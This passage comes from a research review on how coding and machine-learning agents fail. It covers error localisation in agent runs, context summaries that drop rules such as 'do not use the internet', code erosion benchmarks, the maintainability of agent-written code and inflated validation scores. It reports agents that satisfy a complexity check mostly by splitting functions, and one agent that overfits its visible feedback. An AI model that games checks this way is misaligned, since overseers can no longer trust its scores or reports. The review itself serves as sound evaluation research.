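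The diagnostic tool TrajAudit found the exact step where the error occurred in 52% of the runs. In 81% of its wrong diagnoses, it picked a step that was too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. Depending on the model used, accuracy was 19% to 26% when the error came in the first fifth of the run and 54% to 57% when it came near the middle. After an early mistake, the run has no clear change from good work to bad, so the tool often picked the step where a flawed plan first appeared in the code.

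This casts doubt on the failure labels for SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the last 20 turns of each failed run and had it choose one cause. They chose 20 because it matched human judgements better than 10 or 40. But runs could last 50 turns, so GPT-5 did not have the first 30 turns of the longest ones. The failed terminal runs were shorter, with a median length of 27 steps, but even in a run of that length the last 20 steps begin at step 8, just after the median decisive error.

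The most common label for Claude Sonnet 4's failures was "context overflow", meaning the agent ran out of room. Deng and colleagues give its share as 35.6%, although the counts in their table come to 171 of 533, or 32%. For GPT-5, the count was only 10 of 541. These labels may accurately describe how the runs ended, but they don't show that an agent lost something it needed. An agent that misunderstood the bug at step 4 could also fill its context by reading irrelevant files.

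Annotators can even blame an agent for a fault in the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues scanned one set of 58 runs and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original human annotators attributed 21 of the 25 failures to a different agent, most often the one that browsed the web.

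In a larger study, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in software and terminal runs and separated new mistakes from those that followed from something earlier. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the largest group at 45%, but only about a third of them were new, compared with about 69% of reasoning mistakes.

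Rahman and colleagues also found that noticing a mistake is quite separate from recovering from it. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests led them to correct it. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. The researchers treat this contrast as preliminary, and the tasks differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that a test that identifies the fault can help an agent recover from a mistake it missed, whereas an agent with only a vague sense that something is wrong often makes the wrong repair.

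Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, because the failure built up over several weak decisions. For those runs, it makes little sense to ask which fact was missing at the decisive step.

### Weak runs that pass, and a verifier that picks better ones

Some agents skip the same checks and still pass. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 passing OpenHands runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a branching map of known solutions, then scored other runs by how well they covered the map and how sensibly the agent moved between exploring, editing and testing.

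"Lucky Passes" made up 10.7% of the passing runs. These included 42 runs that reached a fix through repeated, poorly organised attempts, 41 with a partial fix that still passed the tests, and 19 short runs with no verification. The share ranged from 0.5% of passing runs with Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% with GPT-4.1.

The score can't establish that a run was "lucky", because it measures similarity to other agents' solutions as well as good order, and its cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues describe 15 of the 122 lucky runs as valid but unusual solutions. Still, the study is a useful warning for research on failures. An unverified edit in a failed run may not have caused the failure, since similar edits sometimes pass.

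The record of a run can still help separate good attempts from bad ones. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to label each step as correct or incorrect. On similar work, the best of six much larger models had found the exact first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs.

Scout can then choose among several finished attempts at the same task. Compared with a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3% and 75.8% respectively.

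These gains show that the runs contained usable evidence of their own quality, but Scout judged the attempts after they had ended, so it remains unclear whether an agent would correct itself if Scout interrupted it. The method also takes a lot of compute, since the agent made about five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench and three on SWE-bench. The larger gain on terminal tasks may partly reflect Scout's training data, most of which came from the terminal.

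### Testing for information that is really lost

None of these studies removed a fact from an agent's context and measured the effect. Varying when the agent receives its requirements comes closer to that test. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a benchmark of 20 machine learning papers with 371 components to implement, and compares agents that receive the specification over time with agents that get it all at once.

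A worse result with the gradual specification would not prove that the agent forgot a requirement. An agent that learns a requirement late may already have written code that makes the requirement hard to add, as in the code-search program that assumed Python everywhere. *SpecPath and Specification-Path Sensitivity* (2026) describes a related test by Wu and colleagues, in which different conversations lead to the same final specification. This rules out differences in what the user ultimately wanted, but it doesn't show whether the agent forgot a requirement or kept following an outdated one.

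Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested for lost information more directly by checking which of a task's rules the summaries kept. Their agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that by default replaces the whole history with a summary. In the ProgramBench benchmark, the agents had to recreate a command-line program that they could run but whose code they couldn't read. The first message gave three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After the scaffold condensed the history, the agent still had a rule only if the summary repeated it.

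On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The first summary therefore dropped about a third of the rules, while the fall from two remaining rules to one over the next nine summaries implies an average loss of only about 7% each time. A rule still present after the first summary seems fairly likely to be kept in the next. This is a rough calculation, because runs with ten summaries may differ in other ways from runs with one.

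Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the scaffold condensed at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, even though the lower limit meant at least 15 condensations per run for GPT-5.4. But on a benchmark of reproducing research papers, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 with the lower limit instead of about 0.60.

Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. An agent can reread its code to see what it has built, but no file records that it must stay off the internet. They found a similar pattern in real conversations between users and coding agents: condensing them removed instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In the hospital project, the goal of predicting return visits would probably survive. An instruction never to upload patient records would be more likely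 to be lost, because an agent that obeyed it would leave no trace of it in the code.

Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test, COMPINT, in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived only about 17% of the time. COMPINT mostly used open-weight models with shorter contexts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The ProgramBench result comes from only two programs, with two runs per program for each model and setting, and another model judged whether the summaries contained the rules. Even when a summary omits a rule, the agent won't necessarily break it, since it may have no reason to copy the original.

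To test whether agents break a rule because it is missing or because they don't use it, a researcher could compare three versions of the same run: one that keeps the rule word for word, one that deletes it, and one that keeps it and adds a reminder just before the agent could break it. If agents broke the rule more often when it was deleted, that would show that losing it matters. If they broke it less often with the reminder than with the rule alone, that would show that they fail to use rules they still have. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* comes close to the first version, measuring how often agents break explicit rules in their system prompt over time.

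Many tests of condensing can't detect lost instructions. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), for example, keeps the original instructions word for word and condenses only the work that follows. OpenHands similarly keeps the first four events, so the three ProgramBench rules would normally survive condensing, but a rule that the user added at step 50 could still be lost.

Some loss is unavoidable if the scaffold has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. *KVMem* (2026) puts this as a short argument. Let H₁ and H₂ be two different histories, and C(H) the summary of a history. A summary leaves things out, so there can be two histories for which

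C(H₁) = C(H₂)

In one history, the hospital agent might have found that patient numbers are reused across hospitals, and in the other that they are unique. If both histories are summarised as "data loaded and checked", the summary doesn't show which is true. The model can still recheck the table, so the argument matters most for facts recorded only in the history.

Summarising an agent's history can hurt its performance even when the agent can look everything up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated set of apps where earlier information remained available on request. Summaries still made the agents perform worse, while simply deleting older history remained competitive as long as the length limit was not too tight. The paper suggests that a summary can mislead the agent about how far it has got, but it could not fully separate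 this effect from missing facts, or from facts that were in the summary but that the agent failed to use.

### What notes and saved histories changed

Salle and colleagues wrote the whole conversation to a file before each condensation and told the agent where to find it. This should have helped if lost information were the main problem, but it did not improve results on any of their three benchmarks. On the research-paper tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the file as without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The drop could partly be chance, because there were only three papers and two runs of each.

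A likely reason is that an agent has to suspect something is missing before it searches. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes errors made in condensing the history as silent, and as impossible to recover from once the original is gone. Saving the history makes recovery possible, but the agent still gets no sign of the error. An agent whose summary omits the rule against internet access has no obvious reason to open an old transcript before it downloads something.

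Saved information can also preserve a mistake. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the mistake would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study. In 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

If the scaffold repeats a rule in every prompt, as OpenHands does with standing instructions, the agent can't lose the rule but may still neglect it. *OPRD* (2026) proposes to reduce neglect through training. One copy of the model receives reminders about the user's constraints and the latest feedback, and a second copy learns to behave the same way without them. A developer who can't retrain the model can have the scaffold run a check instead. In the hospital project, the scaffold could withhold all scores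 while any patient appears in both the training and validation sets. This would work whether the agent had lost the rule, ignored it or simply never checked for overlap.

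## Is code written by agents harder to build on?

A simple check for overlapping patients would have caught the hospital agent's bad split. No comparable check exists for the two copies of its date function, which both worked when the agent wrote them and would cause trouble only if somebody changed just one. Researchers therefore look for fragile code either by measuring a program's structure as an agent extends it, or by having an agent build on the code and counting how often the agent fails.

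Agents' code gets more tangled and repetitive as they extend it, and agents do somewhat worse when they build on agents' code than on people's. The tangles and repetition seem to explain little of that difference, and behaviour that was already wrong in the inherited code explains more of it.

### One program, extended four times

In the May 2026 version of SlopCodeBench, agents build each program in three to eight stages, with 196 stages across all programs. Orlanski and colleagues specify only each program's external behaviour, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent sees only a few examples and chooses the files, functions and data structures itself. At every later stage, it has to work with its own earlier design or replace it.

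The code-search problem has five stages. In the first, the program reads a folder of Python files and a list of rules, and prints one line for each match. A rule is either an exact piece of text or a regular expression. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and lets a rule apply to only some languages. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code, such as `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any single expression. In later stages, the program must rewrite the code it finds and resolve conflicts when two rewrites affect the same lines.

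One agent kept adding branches to its function `find_matches_in_file`, which was 117 lines long by the fifth stage. The function checked the kind of rule, ran the right search, and then checked the kind of rule again to decide how to handle each match. Adding another kind of rule would probably require editing the function in several places.

### How the two measures work

Structural erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function that makes no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds roughly one more. SlopCodeBench combines this with the function's length to give its complexity mass:

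mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Because of the square root, a function that is four times as long but equally complex has only twice the mass. Erosion is then a share:

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 9-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Each small one has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, so the ten total 90. Erosion is 200/290, or 0.69.

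Erosion is a share, so a program doesn't score higher merely by growing. But the score depends heavily on how the programmer divides the code into functions. Splitting the large function into three, with complexities of 7, 7 and 8, would reduce erosion from 0.69 to zero, even though the program would make the same decisions.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of a few hundred patterns for wasteful code, such as converting data to text and straight back. A line that meets both criteria counts once.

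### The code decays as agents extend it

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 agents, and none solved any problem from the first stage to the last. The best, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 14.8% of stages under the strict rule, which counts a stage only if the agent passes the tests for it and all earlier stages. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate on the core tests at 67.3%, compared with 66.8% for GPT-5.5.

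The strict rate is weak evidence of whether the code was hard to extend, because an agent that misses one unusual case at the first stage and never fixes it fails every later stage under this rule, even if its design is excellent. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of stages when only the tests for the current stage counted.

The structural measures are more relevant. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program went from 3.6 highly complex functions to 23.7, and the complexity of its most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Some of that growth is natural in a program that keeps gaining features, so the rise in erosion, which is measured as a share, is a better sign of decay.

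In one problem, called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 had to build a command-line tool for managing shared resources. At first, the tool's main function had 38 lines and used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth stage, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop. Each of seven options had two branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, and the agent never wrote a helper function to handle both. The main function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92, which increased its mass, by the formula above, from about 80 to about 1,425.

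Most of the increase in verbosity came from this kind of copying. Duplication grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

Training may partly explain why agents write verbose code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, notes that training on human preferences often rewards longer answers, and that a common method of training on checkable tasks also lengthens answers, particularly wrong ones. Neither finding comes from research on code quality, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

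### Human projects decay too, but more slowly

To find out whether this happens to software in general, Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements at 13,667 points in the histories of 473 open-source Python projects.

| | Agents' code | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
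| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The averages are far apart. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent's program.

The rates are harder to compare. Each step for an agent is a whole new specification, but for a human project it is the interval between two sampled changes, which could contain a small fix or months of work. The agents also wrote small tools from scratch within a few stages, while many of the human projects were mature libraries that people had already reorganised several times. Giving human programmers the SlopCodeBench specifications one at a time would allow a fairer comparison.

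A high verbosity score isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which contains code for many language models, scores 0.451, about the same as the average for programs written by agents. Its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models, which produces a lot of duplicate code.

### Newer models write less repetitive code, but erosion persists

In the original tests, OpenAI's models improved from one generation to the next and Anthropic's did not. Newer results come from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard as of late November 2026. "Effort" is the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

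| Model | Effort | Strict pass rate | Core pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | High | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
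| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Verbosity has fallen a lot, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting is slightly below the average for human projects. Erosion has not shown the same decline. GPT-6 Astra scores worse on it than GPT-5.5 at either setting, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol reaches 0.79 at medium effort.

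The effort setting matters about as much as the model generation. Raising it from medium to extra high lowered Opus 5.5's erosion from 0.70 to 0.50, but each stage cost about four times as much and pass rates fell slightly.

### Asking for clean code, and measuring it during the run

Orlanski and colleagues also tested two prompts, both meant to produce better code, on three OpenAI models. In one, they told the agent to avoid specific faults such as huge functions, heavy nesting and long chains of conditions. In the other, they told it to plan before writing.

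The prompt against specific faults worked well in one respect. The paper's abstract says that such guidance reduced initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third, which is about right for verbosity but seems too low for erosion. In the detailed results, average erosion fell by 34% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 45% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for GPT-5.5. (These figures are averages over all the stages, so the initial reductions may differ.)

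The code still got worse from there, at much the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4 with the prompt against specific faults ended with better code than it started with. Both prompts also raised the agents' cost by about 12% and tended to lower the strict pass rate. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 14.8% (29 stages) to 9.2% (18 stages).

The trouble may be that a general instruction doesn't identify which function has become too complex. After every turn in which the agent changed code, the scaffold in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) listed any changed function with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify it. A comparison group got equally frequent reminders about code quality without the measurements.

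On SlopCodeBench, adding the list of functions removed nearly all the erosion. With the reminder alone, erosion in the final programs averaged 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the list, it stayed at or below 0.022 at every stage. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the reminder alone lowered erosion by 0.383, leaving only about 0.045 for the list to remove.

So the decay is not inevitable, at least by this measure. But an agent can improve its score by splitting a large function into pieces, as in the example with complexities of 7, 7 and 8. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions with a single caller back into that caller, in both groups. For the three models with substantial erosion, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. The agents did simplify the code somewhat, since the total number of branches fell by 14% to 21%, but most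 of the improvement came from splitting code into smaller functions.

This fits the explanation that whatever isn't checked gets worse. Once the scaffold checked complexity, the agents kept it low, mostly in the way the check made easiest.

Simpler code did not make the programs more correct. When the feedback also covered gaps in the agents' own tests, the final pass rate on SlopCodeBench was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 higher. Some alternative analyses found a small but statistically significant loss. On the other two benchmarks, the average gains were small and could have been due to chance.

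### The same task on human code and on agent code

A direct test of fragile code is to give an agent the same task twice, once on top of code that people wrote and once on top of code that an agent wrote. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built such pairs from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two similar benchmarks:

1. They took a real project just before a bug fix or new feature, and emptied out the functions that the change would affect.
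2. An agent refilled those functions from a written description. Its version had to pass the project's existing tests, and it could not already contain the later change.
3. An agent using the same model then made the change, starting either from the original human code or from the refilled version.

Any consistent difference in success at the last step should come from who wrote the functions. Patel and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. Agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by 1.0 to 13.1 percentage points, equally well in one and better in three. An earlier abstract of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, described a consistent drop of 1 to 13 points, which leaves out those four exceptions.

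Several of the comparisons cover too few tasks to mean much on their own. The smallest benchmark had 16 tasks that all four models could attempt, so GPT-5's drop of 12.5 points amounts to two tasks. On another, with 32 tasks, every difference is a single task. SWE-Bench Pro gives firmer evidence because it has about 260 shared tasks. Three models lost between 7 and 13 points on it, and GPT-5 gained less than one point.

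The pattern is much clearer across all the runs, where agents completed 1,362 tasks on human code and 1,231 on agent code, a drop of roughly five percentage points. In 454 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with one version of the code and failed with the other. It succeeded with the human version in 64% of those pairs, though the split should be about even if authorship made no difference.

### What made the agent code worse

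Patel and colleagues compared the human and agent versions on four measures of complexity and length. Before the second change, none of the four differences predicted which version the agent would fail on.

Differences in how the functions handled bad input were a better predictor. For example, the original function might raise an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version silently substituted an empty value and continued. Both versions passed the existing tests. Where the agent had changed this kind of behaviour, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

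But these differences explain only a minority of the failures. Among the cases where the agent succeeded only on the human code, a language model traced the failing test to a change in behaviour in just 21%. In 74%, the failure seemed unrelated to such a change, and its cause remains unknown. The statistical model included twelve factors but explained little of the variation.

The study may also understate the importance of structure. In the first step, the agents followed a detailed description to fill in a few functions whose names and inputs were already fixed. They had little opportunity to choose a bad overall design, like that of the code-search program that assumes every file is Python. Because the structure hardly varied, the study can't show that structure is unimportant.

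Calling this "maintainability" is also difficult because the hidden tests for the second task came from a project that already contained the human code. If those tests depend on a detail of the human code's behaviour that the existing tests never checked, an agent that gets this detail wrong in the first task will fail later, however readable its code is. The failure would then come from a hidden defect in the first task's code, and the remedy would be a better test.

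### Inherited failures or bad structure?

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two possibilities more directly. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with the agents' own. The study used five coding systems, including OpenHands and Claude Code, each with two models, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts.

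Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code, close to the overall drop in Patel and colleagues' experiment. When all the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the drop was 14 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%.

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's starting code passed the tests for the earlier changes:

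| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Difference on the new task alone | Difference when earlier tests must pass too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

When the inherited code worked, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. Both differences in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the harm came from the other two thirds of cases, where the inherited code was already broken. The agents hardly ever repaired it, as in FeatureArc, where most later failures involved an earlier fault.

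In one of the examples, an agent working on a program that reads lists of code changes split the input into lines incorrectly and failed the first task's hidden tests. It reused the faulty logic on the next task and failed again. The same agent solved that second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

Another example looks more like poor design. To make a scheduling library work with Python 3, a developer added a definition that fixed an outdated command throughout the file. The agent replaced the command only in the function the task mentioned. It failed the next task when it started from its own code, but solved it when it started from the developer's.

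The overall result does not rule out structural problems over a longer period. The typical change in this study was 17 lines in one file, and no sequence had more than three changes. Poor structure may take dozens of changes to become a serious obstacle. The groups in the table also differ in difficulty, because agents tend to pass the earlier tests on easier projects. Within each group, however, the tasks were the same for both starting points.

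The result partly conflicts with that of Patel and colleagues, whose agents lost about five points even though they also had to pass the existing tests before the second task. The most likely reason is that their agents rewrote the functions that the next task would change, so any unnoticed difference in behaviour would interfere directly with that task. Pan and colleagues' agents often worked in a different part of the program from one change to the next, and they ran on newer models.

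### What happens to agent code after people accept it

All these experiments leave out the people who review, correct and reject code in real projects. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code after 182 open-source projects accepted it, between May 2025 and May 2026. They traced every added line to see whether a later change altered or removed it, and classified the purpose of each of those changes.

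Developers did not replace agents' lines significantly more often than human lines. The hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines disappeared divided by the rate for human lines, was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.45. This is consistent with agents' lines disappearing at anywhere from a 15% lower rate to a 45% higher one. The interval is wide because projects differed so much from one another.

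The reasons for the changes did differ. At any given time, agents' lines were 49% more likely to need corrective work, which includes bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier changes. For bug fixes alone, the figure was 51%. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals from about 5% to more than 110%.

The difference is modest in absolute terms. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. A bug fix can also change a line that didn't cause the bug, for instance to pass an extra value to a function.

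Xia and Miller identified agents' work by the names and signatures on each change, so some of the code they counted as human-written probably came from AI tools that left no mark. This would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Results from an earlier period are more favourable, but they vary by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared changes proposed by five commercial agents and by human programmers from December 2024 to July 2025. The table shows how many of each group's changes were accepted, and how many of the accepted changes were followed by a reversal within 90 days.

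| Author | Changes accepted | Reversed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Human programmers | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human programmers. Codex's changes were reversed less often, and Devin's more often. This doesn't show that Codex wrote the best code, because people chose which agent to use and what to ask of it. If Codex users mostly requested small, well-defined changes, we would expect a low rate of reversals. The measure is also rough. Kraishan looked for reversals in the history of the file that each change had altered most, so if that file was edited often, the reversal of some other change might be counted.

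The same study found that Claude Code's changes needed the least follow-up for their size, with a median of 0.5 later changes per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But the typical Claude Code change was nearly ten times as long, at 495 lines versus 52 for people. A single later change to the same file therefore counts as 0.2 per 100 lines for Claude Code and 1.9 for a person, so most of this advantage may come from dividing by length.

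### How much do reviewers filter out?

Studies of accepted code can make agents look better than they are, because maintainers reject the worst work. Maintainers had accepted only 43% of Copilot's proposals, and we don't know how well the rest would have held up. Reviewers also ask for corrections before they accept a change, so the quality of the final code is partly due to them. Human proposals go through review too, but maintainers accepted a much larger share of them.

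Xia and Miller's results give some support to the idea that review matters. Agents' lines tended to disappear faster, relative to human lines, in projects that accepted more changes without review. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that went unreviewed. However, the result was only just statistically significant, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

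This may partly explain why the field studies' results differ from those of SlopCodeBench, in which nobody reviews the code for up to eight stages. If a team reads and corrects agents' code, its projects will probably decay more slowly than the ones in the benchmark. Letting agents extend their own work for weeks is much closer to the benchmark's conditions, and the reassuring figures on accepted code are of little use for predicting how those projects will turn out.

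### Does erosion predict anything that matters?

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no relationship between how eroded the code was after one stage and the agents' pass rate at the next. The correlation was −0.018, where 0 means no linear relationship. If erosion made programs harder to extend, agents should fail more often after a stage that left the code badly eroded. Erosion was weakly correlated with the cost of the next stage, at 0.167.

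The number of lines did better on both counts, at −0.212 for passing and 0.502 for cost. That may be because longer programs take more reading, or because programs are longest in the late stages, when the specifications are most demanding.

Other results support this. In Chapados and colleagues' experiment, lowering erosion almost to zero did not help agents pass more tests. Pan and colleagues found that none of six properties of agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, predicted when an agent would fail on its own working code but succeed on the developers' code. The most popular human projects had slightly higher erosion than the hobby projects (0.37 against 0.33). *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026), which compares two ways of organising a program while an agent keeps changing it, found that the erosion measure tended in the opposite direction to its main result.

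Erosion does not capture the hospital project's duplicated date function, because both copies are short and simple. Verbosity would count the duplicated lines but would not distinguish them from harmless repetition. Neither measure is designed to detect the hard-coded path to a temporary file.

The measures may still be useful, though. All of these tests measure whether another agent can make the next change, usually in a small program and after only a few earlier changes. An agent can read a function with 92 paths in seconds, but a person might struggle to find a bug in it. Patel and colleagues left human programmers out because recruiting enough of them would have been impractical. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler structure to help as programs grow towards millions of lines, which is reasonable but has not yet been tested.

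A suitable experiment would start with two versions of the same program, one badly eroded and one not, that pass the same hidden tests. Agents and human programmers would make several dozen further changes to each, and researchers would count the failures, regressions and hours worked. Until someone does this, a developer who wants to know whether an agent's code is safe to build on will learn more from testing its behaviour thoroughly, including how it handles bad input, than from its erosion score.

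## Do machine learning agents overfit, or are their scores unreliable?

A machine learning agent constantly tests its work, using validation scores to decide which solutions to keep. This helps only if the scores are right. In the hospital project, the agent expected to score 0.83 on new patients and got 0.72. Such a gap can come from overfitting, where the agent has tuned its solutions to its validation data, or from scores that are simply wrong. People often call both overfitting, but the remedies differ. Overfitting requires more or fresh data, while wrong scores require taking control of the scoring away from the agent.

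In the experiments so far, unreliable scores seem to explain more of the gap than overfitting does, though no experiment has cleanly separated the two. Clear overfitting appears when the validation set is tiny or when the agent can read the validation answers.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose an agent trains 100 models that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.80, and scores each one on 1,000 fresh examples. Chance moves each score up or down, with a standard error of

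√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value:

expected best score ≈ 0.80 + 2.5 × 0.0126 ≈ 0.83

The agent reports 0.83, but its model scores 0.80 on new data. The whole gap comes from picking the highest score, not from a mistake by the agent or from any model overfitting.

This inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 10 models would score about 0.82 and the best of 1,000 about 0.84. More validation data reduces the inflation. With 4,000 examples per model instead of 1,000, the best of 100 would score about 0.816.

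Agents often score many candidates on the same validation set, so the errors in those scores are correlated. If the set happens to contain few hard examples, all 100 scores rise together. Only the luck that differs between models affects which one scores highest. If any two models' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it halves, and the best model scores about 0.816 on average. The shared luck can still move every score by about 0.01 in either direction, but this shift doesn't grow as the agent tries more models.

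Sharing a validation set also leads to better choices. Suppose one of the 100 models has a true accuracy of 0.81 and the rest 0.80. If each model is scored on its own fresh examples, the better model has about a 6% chance of scoring highest. With a shared set and the same correlation of 0.75, its chance is about 19%.

### Four causes of the same gap

| Cause | What happens | Example from the hospital project |
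|---|---|---|
| Choosing on noise | The agent keeps the highest score, which is partly luck | The best of 40 models scores 0.75 in validation and 0.74 on new patients |
| Fitting the validation set | Earlier scores guide later attempts, so the solutions come to suit that particular set | The agent adjusts its features until they suit these particular patients |
| Leaked labels or scoring bugs | The score does not measure what it should | The model recognises patients it trained on |
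| Changing splits | The agent scores its candidates on different data, so it can't compare them fairly | The score jumps when the agent stops splitting by patient |

The mistake at step 40 combined a changed split with a leak.

An agent would choose partly on noise even if it wrote all its solutions before seeing any scores. To fit the noise, it has to use the scores when writing new solutions. This can happen in a search like AIDE's, which keeps building on the best-scoring script. If that script leads because of luck, the scripts built on it make many of the same predictions, so their scores benefit from some of the same luck.

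A coding agent clearly overfit in an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026). It looked for a way to choose 32 of 107 computer-use tasks so that a model's results on them would predict its score on all 107. The agent could check its methods against results from six models, but the experimenters withheld the results of a seventh. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh went from 3.90 to 4.00.

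Luck is unlikely to explain an error of almost zero after only 34 attempts, so the agent probably used the feedback to fit those six models. But overfitting was easy because the validation set had only six results and there are roughly 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107. The experiment therefore shows that agents can overfit badly, but not that they usually do.

### Bugs and leaks

The appendix to the AIRA2 paper, by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, describes a scoring bug from a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The contest scored predictions by log-loss, which is 0 for perfect predictions and about 1.10 for giving all three outcomes equal probability.

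The agent's script turned the outcomes into text labels, such as "winner_model_b", although a comment in the code described them as 0, 1 and 2. The script then passed the numbers 0, 1 and 2 to the scoring function as the expected labels. None of the labels matched, so the function returned a loss of 0.0 whatever the predictions were, and the search treated an unremarkable model as perfect.

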